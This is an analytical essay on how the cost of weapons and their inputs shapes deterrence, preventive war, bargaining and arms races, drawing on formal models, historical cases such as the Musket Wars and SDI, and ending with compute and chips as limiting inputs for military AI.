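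The price needed to deter a state from building a weapon depends on how long the weapon's advantage lasts. In a revised appendix to their article, Debs and Monteiro (2016) analyse a game without a last period, in which the weapon keeps its value for ever. The condition becomes δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ (1 − δ)k. Suppose the weapon raises B's share by 0.4 per period and δ is 0.9. A price of 0.36 deters B in the two-period game, but the endless game requires a price of 3.6. A much lower price is therefore enough to deter B from building a weapon that will soon be obsolete than one that will matter for decades.

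Below the deterrent price, peace depends on whether A can see B arming and would punish it. If a preventive war costs A more than the coming shift in power, A lets B arm. If war is cheaper than that, A will attack once it knows that B has started. B then has to estimate its chance of escaping notice. Let s be the probability that A detects a programme that exists (A never sees one that does not). B stays unarmed if

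(1 − s)δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k.

A needs better intelligence to deter B when the weapon is cheaper. In the two-period example, with a discounted gain of 0.36, A needs a 50 percent chance of detection to deter B if the weapon's price is 0.18, and a 75 percent chance if the price is 0.09.

If A's intelligence isn't good enough, neither side can settle on a fixed course. If B always armed, A would always attack, so arming would be pointless. If B never armed, A would never attack, so B could safely arm. In equilibrium, B arms some of the time, and A sometimes attacks without having detected any arming. The table gives the results for a preventive war that destroys 0.09 of value and a detection rate of 50 percent.

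| Price of the weapon | Detection rate that would deter B | Chance that B arms | Chance of preventive war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or more | None needed | 0 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.045 | 87.5% | 40% | 80% |

In the last two rows, halving the price makes A attack more often but doesn't make B arm more often. This is because each side's behaviour has to keep the other undecided. A compares the size of the power shift with the cost of war, and the price of the weapon affects neither, so B's chance of arming stays at 40 percent. B compares the price with its chance of arming without being attacked, so when the price falls, only a higher risk of attack stops B from arming every time. At a price of 0.09, B had not armed in half of these wars, and at 0.045 the proportion rises to 56 percent.

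This result about price follows from Debs and Monteiro's formula for the probability of war, though they do not state it. The percentages depend entirely on the numbers chosen, and real governments do not decide at random whether to invade. The direction of the effect is more credible, because it requires only that a rival cannot tell whether a cheap programme exists.

### Paying a rival not to build

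A could also offer B concessions to stay unarmed. *Bargaining over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2019) studies deals in which A gives B a larger share for as long as B does not build. If the weapon is very expensive, B's threat to build is not credible, so B neither builds nor gets concessions. In a middle range of prices, the threat is credible, so A makes concessions and B does not build.

A simplified version of the bargain shows what A has to pay. Suppose that preventive war is too costly for A to consider, and that A offers B a share x in every period. If B accepts and keeps its word, it gets x for ever. If it takes x now and builds secretly, it pays k and gets w(1) from the next period on. B keeps its word if

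x ≥ w(1) − k(1 − δ)/δ.

Let B's share be 0.3 without the weapon and 0.7 with it, and let δ be 0.9 again. If the weapon's price is 3.6 or more, A can give B just the 0.3 it would get without the weapon. At a price of 1.8, A has to give 0.5, and at 0.9 it has to give 0.6. Below about 0.63, A does better by keeping the whole stake for one more period and letting B build, so the deal collapses. A deal saves the price of the weapon, and at such low prices that saving is too small to make the deal worthwhile for A.

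Cheaper inputs can therefore change how states divide a stake even if no new state acquires the weapon. B gains from the fall in price because its threat to build has become more credible. In 1994, for example, the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. Studies that count weapons programmes would miss most of this effect, since a state that was paid not to acquire nuclear weapons looks the same in the data as one that never wanted them.

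In Debs and Monteiro's endless game, paying B to stay unarmed gives A an additional reason to attack. They assume that a preventive war sets B back by a certain number of periods, during which A would not have to pay to keep B unarmed. The deal survives only if the concessions are small compared with the cost of the war, spread over those periods. Patience does not guarantee this, because a patient B also demands more.

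### When armed peace costs more than conflict

So far, a higher price has made peace more likely. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find a case in which it makes conflict more likely. In their model, B pays k for each attempt to get the weapon, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ, so B may need many. A can tolerate the programme or respond in a way that is costly. "Conflict" here means any such response, including sanctions, limited strikes and an arms build-up of A's own as well as invasion.

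Here k is the price of one attempt, so the cost of the whole programme depends on how long it takes. B pays k in the first period. With probability 1 − λ it fails and pays again a period later, and so on. The expected total, with later payments discounted, is

k + δ(1 − λ)k + [δ(1 − λ)]²k + … = k/(1 − δ(1 − λ)).

Everything B spends in this way is lost to both sides. If armed peace wastes enough value, too little may remain to give each state as much as it could get from conflict.

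Suppose that δ is 0.9, so the whole stake is worth 10, and that each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. Conflict would leave A with 6 and an unarmed B with 3, and destroy the remaining 1. Once armed, B could expect 6. An attempt is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 3, or 0.27, to B on average.

- If an attempt costs 0.1, the programme has an expected cost of about 0.5. That leaves 9.5 to divide, which is more than the 9 that the two states could get from conflict, so A tolerates the programme.
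- If an attempt costs 0.25, the expected cost is about 1.3. Only 8.7 remains, which cannot give A its 6 and B its 3, and conflict follows.
- If an attempt costs 0.3, it costs more than it gains, so B does not try.

The danger is greatest when the weapon is expensive but still just worth having. A cares about B's spending because A ends up paying part of it. B would rather fight than accept less than 3 after its costs, so A has to give B enough to reach that amount.

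A high price raises the risk of conflict only when the programme is slow or uncertain enough that B needs to be paid in the meantime. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that, if B's prospects of arming are good enough, it will accept getting nothing today to keep the programme going. B then bears the whole cost itself, and k cancels out of the condition for conflict.

Slowing a programme is also different from making it more expensive. In the example, raising the cost of an attempt from 0.1 to 0.25 leads to conflict. But if each attempt at that higher cost has only a 5 percent chance of success, B gives up, because the expected gain halves to 0.135, which is less than the cost. An export control may do both, by forcing a buyer to pay smugglers and by leaving it with worse parts.

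In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) calls the general argument "costly peace" and uses it to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The invasion is puzzling because Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction to remove. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. They say American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded that it had not suspended them. Coe argues that the expected costs of arming, and of efforts to prevent it, could still make peace look more expensive than war. The case also fits Debs and Monteiro's account, in which a state attacks because it can't be sure that its rival has not armed. This case alone is not enough to tell which explanation is better, because Iraq was both expensive to contain and hard to monitor.

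Coe and Vaynman explain why Iraq did not simply let inspectors look anywhere. Inspectors who can catch cheating may also learn things that would help in an attack. Iraq believed that the United States would use such knowledge to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so it obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in great-power arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. The agreements that succeeded mostly covered things a rival could count from outside, such as battleships.

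A low price makes this problem worse. In the model, B's temptation to cheat on a deal is the expected gain from an attempt minus its cost, k, so a cheaper attempt requires closer monitoring. If A would otherwise tolerate the programme, a lower price also means that the two sides save less by agreeing to stop it. Coe and Vaynman add that monitoring is harder for weapons that are small or resemble civilian goods, and they expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance. Cheap weapons are often both small and similar to civilian goods.

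### Why a lower price can help or hurt

A high price may discourage B from arming. It also affects the terms of any deal, because B gives up less by staying unarmed when the weapon is expensive. Once B decides to arm, the money it spends reduces what the two sides can share. A lower price makes conflict more likely by making B's threat to arm more credible. It also makes arming less wasteful, but that effect doesn't increase the likelihood of conflict.

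When a weapon has just become cheap enough to be worth building, whether a further fall in price helps depends largely on what A knows. Coe and Vaynman assume A knows that B will arm without a deal. A must then decide whether it can tolerate B's programme, and a lower price makes the programme easier to tolerate. In Debs and Monteiro's model, A doesn't know whether B has begun, and a lower price makes A's suspicions harder to dismiss.

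The most important question for a government considering export controls is whether they would stop the weapons programme. If they would, there would be no weapon to fight over. If they only made the programme more expensive, and everyone knew it would continue, they might increase the pressure for conflict. In practice, the controls would also delay the programme, and that delay would have a separate effect.

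### How soon a rival will catch up

Bas and Coe leave out the price and concentrate on timing. They assume that the weapon costs little relative to what its owner gains, so any state able to get it will do so, and that neither side can monitor the other well enough to enforce an arms agreement. They consider the first assumption reasonable for their cases because the Soviet Union was large enough and Israel rich enough to pay for a nuclear programme, and European traders sold muskets for goods that Maori tribes had in abundance. It would be wrong for a poor state that cannot meet the entry cost.

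The cost and scarcity of inputs can still matter in this model, but only through λ, the *diffusion probability*, which is now the chance that a state gets the weapon in a given period through its own work, purchase or espionage. Libya had enough money, but its λ was low because suppliers refused to sell and it lacked engineers. λ could be much higher for a weapon that is a computer file.

Suppose that A has the weapon and B does not. Let p10 be A's chance of winning a war now, and p11 its chance once both have the weapon. Bas and Coe's Proposition 2 states that A attacks if

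p10 − cA + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p10 − p11) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(cA + cB).

The inequality compares a war today with the best offer B could make. B can give A the entire stake, worth 1 per period, but only until B gets the weapon. After that, B will demand a new division, and it cannot credibly promise not to.

If p10 = 0.8, p11 = 0.5, both war costs are 0.05 and δ = 0.9, then δ/(1 − δ) is 9 and the condition becomes 0.75 + 2.7λ > 1 + 0.9λ. War follows when λ exceeds about 0.14, meaning that A expects its monopoly to last less than about seven periods.

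War is worth 0.75 per period to A, while peace is worth 1 per period until B catches up and 0.55 afterwards. If λ is 0.1, peace averages about 0.79 after discounting, so A prefers it. If λ is 0.2, the lower payoff arrives sooner and the average falls to 0.71, so A attacks. B would give up more to avoid the war, but it has already offered everything it has.

The threshold rises with the cost of fighting. If both war costs double to 0.1, A attacks only if λ exceeds a third. If both reach 0.15, A never attacks, even if B is sure to have the weapon next period, because the war would cost as much as the shift in power it prevents. Bas and Coe therefore expect preventive war only over weapons that change the balance of power a great deal.

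In the model, the two states do not fight once both have the weapon. Neither expects a further shift in power, so A has no reason to attack preventively and B has no reason to delay its demands. In the example, war between two armed states is worth 0.45 to each, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55. If A still holds more than 0.55, B demands a revision to 0.55, and A accepts because fighting would leave it with less. The division does not change again.

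Catching up brings lasting peace only if there is no further weapon to acquire. Bas and Coe's appendix covers a case where new weapons keep arriving and shifting the balance of power at random. The more often they arrive, the fewer balances of power are peaceful, because whichever side is ahead expects to lose its lead soon.

War can also break out before either side has the weapon. Bas and Coe give an example in which A has a 1 percent chance of getting it in each period and B has a 25 percent chance. A attacks at once, although there would have been peace if either state had obtained the weapon first. It attacks because B will probably get the weapon first and then keep its monopoly for about twenty periods on average, during which A's chance of winning a war would be 10 percent instead of the current 60 percent. States can reason like this only about a weapon whose effects they already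 understand. Most new military technologies make only a modest difference, so a state that does not know what is coming next has little reason to fight over it.

### Muskets, the Soviet bomb and the Six-Day War

The Musket Wars in New Zealand are Bas and Coe's clearest example. European trading and whaling ships began to call on the northern coast in the early nineteenth century, and the Maori tribes there acquired muskets first. They attacked tribes to the south that had none. Earlier fighting between tribes had been intermittent and usually local, and it often caused few deaths. The wars that followed lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter.

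In the model's terms, a musket greatly improved a tribe's chance of winning, and λ was high because the next ship might trade with somebody else. The northern tribes could expect to lose their advantage soon, and any concession from a tribe without muskets would have lasted no longer than that advantage. But muskets also reduced the attackers' losses from fighting, and potatoes, also introduced by Europeans, could feed a war party on a long raid. Bas and Coe infer the preventive motive from the circumstances and offer no testimony from the raids' leaders, so some of the raids may have been simple conquest.

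The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 ended without a war, although President Truman had considered one, at least on paper. In June 1946 he wrote a note to himself that began, "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". Some historians think he held back because such a war would have been hard to fight, since the United States had sent most of its army home, had few bombs and did not know where to aim them. Others think that American leaders had moral objections to an unprovoked attack or believed that the public would not support one.

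Bas and Coe suggest that Washington also thought it had time. They let λ rise each year as B's programme progresses. A may then put off war until B is close to success, at the risk that B succeeds earlier than expected. American intelligence agencies expected a Soviet test by 1953 and thought an earlier one unlikely, but the test came in 1949. Once the United States decided to rearm, it needed only about two years, which Bas and Coe take as a sign that it could have prepared for war earlier had it seen any urgency.

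Bas and Coe trace the mistaken forecast partly to Soviet spying, which the Americans underestimated, and partly to some analysts' belief that the United States had cornered the supply of material for bombs. Groves's uranium purchases did not stop the Soviet programme, but by making it look slow they may have unintentionally weakened the case for attacking it. Bas and Coe concede that their model cannot show whether low expectations or high costs prevented war. They argue, however, that a lack of preparation doesn't prove that war was too expensive, since a government that planned to wait would not have prepared either.

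The Soviet case also shows why a state would hide its progress even when everyone knows that it has a programme. If A could follow every step, it could wait and attack just before B succeeded. Concealment makes that attack harder to time. The more difficult a weapon is to build, the harder it is for outsiders to guess when it will be ready, so a difficult programme gives its owner some protection that a quick and simple one would not.

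The 1967 Six-Day War is a less secure example. Neither Israel nor Egypt had a deliverable nuclear weapon, but Israel was much closer to one. The model implies that Egypt had strong reasons to strike first, but it was Israel that did. Bas and Coe draw on historians who argue that Israel expected an Egyptian attack on its reactor at Dimona and struck to prevent it. Other historians dispute this, as Bas and Coe acknowledge, and the war had several other causes. At most, the case shows that a weapon neither side has yet can add to the reasons for war.

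### When a rival sees only part of the programme

In the 2012 model, A either knows λ or estimates it, and B gets the weapon by chance. Bas and Coe published a fuller model in 2016, and Coe summarises an early version in his dissertation. In that model, B decides whether to invest, its programme has to pass through more than one stage, and A sees only some of B's efforts and progress.

The model then allows three outcomes that the earlier model could not produce together. B may get the weapon before A knows that B is close. A may attack because of a mistaken intelligence estimate. Crises may start, subside and return as A's estimate changes, even though the weapon's price and the cost of war have stayed the same. Coe reports that much of the variation over time comes from chance, such as when the programme makes progress and when A finds out. It is therefore difficult to infer the effect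 of a change in input costs from a single crisis.

It also makes the effect of other costs harder to predict. Suppose A develops better bombers, which make a preventive war cheaper. B has less reason to start a programme that A might destroy, but A has less reason to pay B to give one up. Coe points out that earlier theories could not determine which effect would be larger. In the newer model the answer often depends on the starting point, and a change that reduces the risk of war in one situation may increase it in another.

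*Known Unknowns* attributes preventive war to uncertainty about whether a rival is arming, whereas *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models of shifting power overpredict war because they ignore uncertainty about the balance of power. States keep revising rough estimates of their own and their rivals' strength, so what looks in hindsight like a perfect opportunity to attack may not have looked like one at the time. A government can easily be unsure both whether a rival is arming and how strong it already is relative to that rival.

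In the early version of the newer model, B has another reason to invest. If a state can get a better deal once its programme has made progress, it may start building so that it can demand more in return for stopping. This can undermine an agreement that both sides would otherwise have accepted at the start. A fall in the price of inputs might therefore lead to more weapons programmes without a matching increase in weapons, because states would start some of the new programmes mainly to bargain them away.

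## How unit cost and entry cost shape an arms race

In the bargaining models, a state either has a weapon or lacks it. In an arms race, rivals also decide how many weapons to hold, and each rival's choice depends on the other's. The price of an additional weapon therefore matters as well as the price of the first.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x and y are the arms of two countries, his model has them change over time as follows:

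dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first equation gives the rate at which the first country adds arms. The country arms faster the more arms its rival has (ky) and more slowly the more it already has to maintain (ax). The constant g is its grievance, which makes it arm even against an unarmed rival. The constants l, b and h are the second country's equivalents of k, a and g. Richardson took a and b to stand for the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences, so these two constants include the cost of arms.

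The race settles if both rates of change reach zero. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derives the level at which this happens for the first country,

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl),

and shows that arms move towards it only if ab is greater than kl. Otherwise any departure from that level grows.

Suppose that k and l are both 0.4 and both grievances are 1. If a and b are 0.5, then ab is 0.25 and kl is 0.16, and each country's arms level off at 10. If a and b are 0.3, then ab is only 0.09. The formula now gives an impossible level of minus 10, and both countries' arms grow without limit. If they start with nothing, each has about 17 units after ten years and 64 after twenty, compared with about 6 and 9 when a and b are 0.5.

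Because the condition multiplies a by b, a heavy burden on one country can restrain both. With a at 0.5, the other country's b could fall to 0.32 before the race escalated without limit. Cheaper inputs for one side might therefore set off a build-up by both. But this interpretation holds only if x and y count weapons. If they measure spending, a fall in the price of a weapon does not make a given sum easier to bear, so a and b need not change. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that Richardson left such matters open, and that a and b could equally represent bureaucratic inertia.

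Richardson tested the model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted the yearly increase against the total. The four points lay close to a straight line, which implied that spending would have held steady at about £195 million. Spending above that level grew from £4 million to £94 million in four years, slightly more than doubling each year.

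The fit is striking, but it rests on only four points. Smith notes that military industries pressing for orders at home, or a common third enemy, could produce the same curve. Later researchers have found little evidence of stable Richardson equations in longer series. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 until 1997, when the pattern seems to have broken down, at about the time both went nuclear.

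The main objection to Richardson's model is that its states react without choosing. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, writes that the model contains "no decisions or choices", either about arms or about attacking. Richardson more or less agreed, saying that his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". A government that did stop to think would compare the benefit of another weapon with its cost. Its reaction (k) to its rival would then also depend on the price, and the equations don't show how.

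Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, model each government as choosing how to divide its income between consumption and weapons. An arms race can still settle in their model if each extra weapon eventually adds less to defence than the one before. They found stability easy to establish for short-sighted governments and much harder for governments that try to forecast each other's future arsenals.

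### Choosing how much to buy

Economists usually study the choice with a simpler model, the contest. In the version that *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) treats as standard, two sides compete for a prize V, and each side's share of the prize equals its share of all arms. If the sides have G₁ and G₂ weapons, side 1's share is G₁/(G₁ + G₂). This share can be its chance of winning the whole prize in a war or its portion of a peaceful settlement. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) notes that settlements also depend partly on arms.

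If a weapon costs c, side 1's net gain is

V × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) − cG₁.

It keeps buying until the last weapon brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when

V × G₂/(G₁ + G₂)² = c.

Two equal sides hold the same number, G, so the condition becomes V/4G = c, and each holds V/4c.

When the prize V is 100 and the unit cost c is 1, each side holds 25 weapons. If c falls to 0.5, each holds 50. Halving the cost doubles the arsenals, but each side still spends 25, a quarter of the prize, and still gets half of it. Each would also get half if neither armed, but neither can risk that, because a single weapon takes everything from an unarmed rival. In Caruso and Xiang's *War, Stalemate, and Military Spending*, the prize is whatever the two economies have left after paying for arms, and each state spends a quarter of their combined resources.

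Now let the sides have different costs, c₁ and c₂. Each has its own version of the buying condition, and dividing one by the other gives G₁/G₂ = c₂/c₁. Side 1's share of the prize is therefore

c₂/(c₁ + c₂).

If side 1 pays 1 per weapon and side 2 pays 3, side 1 gets 75 percent. Side 1 holds 18.75 weapons and side 2 holds 6.25. Each side spends 18.75, less than the 25 that each would spend if their costs were equal. The side with expensive weapons gets so little for its money that it spends less, and the other side then needs fewer weapons to stay ahead.

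A fall in cost can thus raise or lower spending, which is highest when the two sides' costs are equal. If side 2 cuts its cost from 3 to 1, it catches up with side 1 and both spend more. If side 1 halves its cost instead, its lead widens and both spend less.

A better weapon has the same effect as a cheaper one. Skaperdas and Vaidya allow one side's arms to count for more than the other's because of better technology or favourable geography. If each of side 1's weapons counts for three of side 2's and the prices are the same, side 1 again gets 75 percent.

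### How many states join

Suppose n equal sides compete. Each gets V/n and spends (n − 1)V/n² on arms, which leaves it with V/n². A state that must first pay an entry cost F will join only if V/n² is at least F, so the number of possessors is about √(V/F), rounded down. In the table, V is 100.

| Entry cost | Possessors | Weapons each if c = 1 | Weapons each if c = 0.5 | Total spent on arms | Total spent on entry |
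|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 18 | 90 | 10 |

In this model, the number of states that possess the weapon depends on entry cost but not on unit cost, which does not appear in √(V/F). Unit cost directly affects how much each state holds, while entry cost affects it only by changing the number of rivals.

Possessors as a group spend the same total whether entry is cheap or expensive. In each row of the table, their spending on entry and arms adds up to the full value of the prize, because states keep joining until the last one just breaks even. When entry is cheaper, they face more rivals and spend the savings on arms.

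### What the lesson depends on

The division between the two costs holds only if all possessors have the same unit cost. If newcomers pay more per weapon than established possessors, unit cost can also limit the number of possessors. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), a paper on competitions between online workers, gives the general solution for unequal contestants, which carries over to arms. If two states pay 1 per weapon, a third that must pay more than 2 stays out even if entry is free. If ten states pay 1, a newcomer stays out if it must pay more than about 1.11.

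Success must also depend on the ratio of the two arsenals. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer contrasted this rule with one in which success depends on the difference between them. Under the ratio rule, 2,000 weapons against 1,000 is equivalent to 20 against 10, so a price cut that doubles both arsenals changes nothing else. Under the difference rule, the stronger side has a much greater advantage with 2,000 against 1,000. As of 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of either rule, so researchers have chosen between them largely for convenience.

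The model also assumes that each weapon costs as much as the last. This assumption fails when a weapon has a high development cost and a low unit cost, which economists call increasing returns. Smith reports that Brito and Intriligator later argued that such technologies make Richardson's approach obsolete. The leading state tends to extend its lead in its chosen weapon, and weaker rivals have a reason to switch to something else, such as terrorism.

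The formula also requires that every possible entrant want the same prize equally and that nobody attack a newcomer before it arms. Nuclear weapons are far from meeting these conditions. By the formula, cutting the entry cost to a quarter doubles the number of possessors, but no such doubling followed the arrival of the centrifuge. The value of the prize, V, was probably small for most of the states that could have built a bomb.

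Finally, the formula V/4c limits the arsenal only if the buyer pays for the weapons. The American armed services paid nothing for the nuclear warheads they ordered, so c was zero for them and the formula set no limit.

Fearon raises a more basic difficulty with contest models, which is that states buy arms only once and never decide whether to attack. In his own model, two states can each add one unit of arms per round, the arms accumulate, and either state may attack at any time. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. Both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other adds none. They stop at 3 units each if m is 1.5, and at 11 each if m is 1.1.

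Unit price does not affect that stopping point, as long as arms are cheap enough to be worth building. Halving the price would halve spending and leave the arsenals as they were, the reverse of what happens in the contest. In a fuller version, where more arms raise the chance of victory gradually, Fearon finds that a change in price could either raise or lower the stopping point. The claim that unit cost governs the size of arsenals is therefore much more reliable for states that use arms to bargain over shares than for states that want only enough to make an attack unprofitable.

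Some states want no army. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, cite a count of 26 out of 196 countries without one. They add a choice between war and peace to the contest model and find that two rivals can stay unarmed if war would be destructive enough, if much of what each produces is safe from seizure, and if neither is much richer than the other.

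### The cost-exchange ratio

The two sides in an arms race often buy different kinds of weapons, with one buying missiles and the other buying the means to stop them. The *cost-exchange ratio* is the attacker's cost for one more weapon divided by the defender's cost of countering it. When the ratio is below 1, the attacker can add weapons for less than the defender pays to counter them.

Suppose that a missile costs 10 and the defender has to fire two interceptors at it, at 8 each. An interceptor is cheaper than a missile, but the attacker spends 10 and the defender spends 16, a ratio of about 0.6. If the attacker adds a decoy that costs 1 and draws two more interceptors, the ratio for the decoy is 1/16. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the price of a single interceptor is a poor guide to the cost of defense. The same arithmetic applies to drones and the missiles that defenders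 fire at them.

The ratio became famous through the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that President Reagan proposed in March 1983. The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) describes the aim as finding out whether new technology could make security depend less on the threat of nuclear retaliation. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms negotiations, announced that any resulting system would have to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin".

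*A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) quotes Nitze's explanation of the third test. Adding defences had to be cheap enough that the other side would have "no incentive to add additional offensive capability to overcome the defense". A defence that failed the test might encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles. In 1986 Nitze made clear that the comparison included countermeasures such as decoys as well as extra missiles. In effect, he required a cost-exchange ratio above 1 after counting everything the attacker might do.

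Arms Control Wonk (2010) links the tests to a plan by Nitze and George Shultz, the Secretary of State, for deep cuts in nuclear forces. Some SDI supporters suspected that Nitze wanted to trade the programme away. He later wrote that American technology could not meet his third test at the time, but that the chance of a breakthrough gave the United States leverage in negotiations.

Nobody knew the actual ratio of countermeasure cost to defence cost, because the defence did not exist. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* cites a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the American system. It argues that countermeasures would cost more, and probably be less effective, than SDI's critics alleged. The Soviet Union and the Heritage Foundation both had an obvious interest in the answer.

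Costlow, a former Pentagon official who worked on missile defence policy, thinks failing the test should never have been enough to rule out a system. He notes that the United States keeps buying aircraft carriers at about $13 billion each, even though a weapon able to sink one surely costs far less. If interceptors stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, he adds, no sensible person would object that the interceptors cost more than the warheads.

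Costlow is right that the ratio cannot tell a government whether a defence is worth having. But Nitze was asking whether the defence would lead the other side to build more, and the carrier comparison doesn't answer that. Costlow's better argument is that the test assumes the opponent will respond, which requires it to know the ratio, have money to spare and prefer to spend it on building more. That assumption is reasonable for the Soviet Union in 1985 but more doubtful for North Korea.

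### When cheap countermeasures end a race

The cost-exchange ratio is c₁/c₂, where c₁ is the attacker's cost of one more weapon and c₂ is the defender's cost of countering it. The contest model gives a rough estimate of how this ratio affects spending. With a prize of 100, each side spends 25 when the ratio is 1, about 22 when it is a half, and about 8 when it is a tenth. The race hardly slows if the attacker's weapons are slightly cheaper than the defence, but it nearly ends if they are vastly cheaper, because the defender sees little point in continuing. A vastly cheaper defence would have the same effect by discouraging the attacker, as Nitze hoped.

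Something like the first outcome happened in 1972, when the two superpowers agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty not to build nationwide defences. According to the White House directive, when the talks began, the United States had concluded that neither side could build effective ones. But the treaty stopped only the race in defences. *The Strategic Concept* records Nitze's complaint that the 1972 agreements had not halted the Soviet build-up of offensive weapons.

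High stakes can keep a race going even when countering a weapon costs more than building it. Suppose the defender pays 3 to counter what costs the attacker 1, but values the prize at 300 while the attacker values it at 100. The defender's higher cost and the attacker's lower valuation cancel out, so each side gets half the prize and neither gives up. The attacker spends 25 and the defender 75. Costlow may well be right that protecting the homeland justifies a high price, but a defender who accepts this argument should expect the other side to keep building.

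Uncertainty has a similar effect. An attacker that does not know how well a defence will work may prepare for the best performance it can imagine. A defender that hopes for a breakthrough may continue despite a poor cost ratio today.

The type of countermeasure also matters. Decoys are useful only against a defence, so an attacker that responds with decoys gives its rival nothing new to fear. Extra warheads can also overwhelm a defence, but they can destroy the rival's missiles and cities as well. The rival then has a reason to add warheads of its own, even if it abandons the defence that prompted the attacker's buildup.

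## Computing power as the limiting input of military AI

The contest and bargaining models take the price of a weapon as given and assume that whoever pays it can use the weapon. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to explain what determines the price and who can use what they buy. His adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its financial and organisational requirements. The financial requirements depend on what the hardware costs and whether commercial industry already makes something similar. The organisational requirements depend on how far an armed force must rethink its main task and which senior officers would lose status.

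Few navies can afford an aircraft carrier, and the Soviet Union spent decades trying to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Railways were much easier to acquire. Merchants wanted to move freight, so dense networks appeared in many countries, and no army could keep an advantage in railways for long.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI. He found that the more computing hardware it takes to create a militarily useful algorithm, the higher the barrier to entry, but that the finished algorithm spreads more easily because it is software. Horowitz calls the hardware cost a unit cost, but it is closer to an entry cost, since a state pays it once for each system, however many copies it makes.

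He described two possible futures. If computing power kept getting cheaper and armed forces could adapt commercial algorithms, AI would spread quickly and nobody would lead for long. Companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might become leaders or fast followers. If training stayed too expensive for companies in most countries, algorithms would spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage. The leaders would also keep their advantage if the most important military algorithms had no civilian counterpart. In that case the United States, China and Russia would compete mainly with one another.

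Both of his cases have partly come true. The cost of matching any given older model has fallen steeply, as in his first case, while the most capable models have become more expensive to train, as in his second. His forecast covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, so it made sense to separate commercial algorithms from military ones. That distinction is less clear for general-purpose models, because a model that finds faults in a bank's software can also look for them in an enemy's network.

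### Which military uses need a frontier model

Training a frontier model, one near the limit of what current systems can do, takes far more compute than training a narrow system. The extent to which compute limits military AI therefore depends on how many military tasks need a frontier model.

Cyber operations probably have the greatest need for a frontier model. Breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps through unfamiliar code, and the defenders may be using AI themselves, so a slightly better model can succeed where a weaker one fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure among possible AI "superweapons". Planning may also need a frontier model. Horowitz thought that algorithms able to coordinate a whole operation at machine speed might require conceptual breakthroughs that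 rivals would struggle to copy, because few businesses need such algorithms.

Other military uses of AI need much less computing power. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video, depends on rapid image recognition. Horowitz points out that this is the same underlying task as tagging holiday photographs. Algorithms for controlling drone swarms already existed in companies and universities when he wrote. Sastry and colleagues favour using compute to govern AI, but concede that it gives little control over small, specialised military models.

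A small model can do some intelligence analysis, such as spotting a tank in a satellite image. Working out what the tank's commander intends, from intercepted messages in several languages and a year of earlier reports, requires a much more general model. This division of tasks is based on what they seem to require, since armed forces publish little about which models they use. It also changes over time, because a task that needs a frontier model this year may need only a modest one in three years.

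### Chips and uranium

If frontier models matter and take enormous amounts of compute to train, then chips might be a limiting input for AI, as fissile material is for nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues compare the two in an appendix. Mining and enrichment turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material. Fabrication turns raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model. Both processes are long and expensive, and both have civilian and military products. They add that the match is inexact because chips process data rather than being the material processed, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

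Hendrycks and colleagues want governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They propose a licence for each sale, a record of every later transfer, inspections to check that chips are where their owners say they are, and tamper-evident cameras in data centres. Whether this would work depends on how closely chips resemble uranium.

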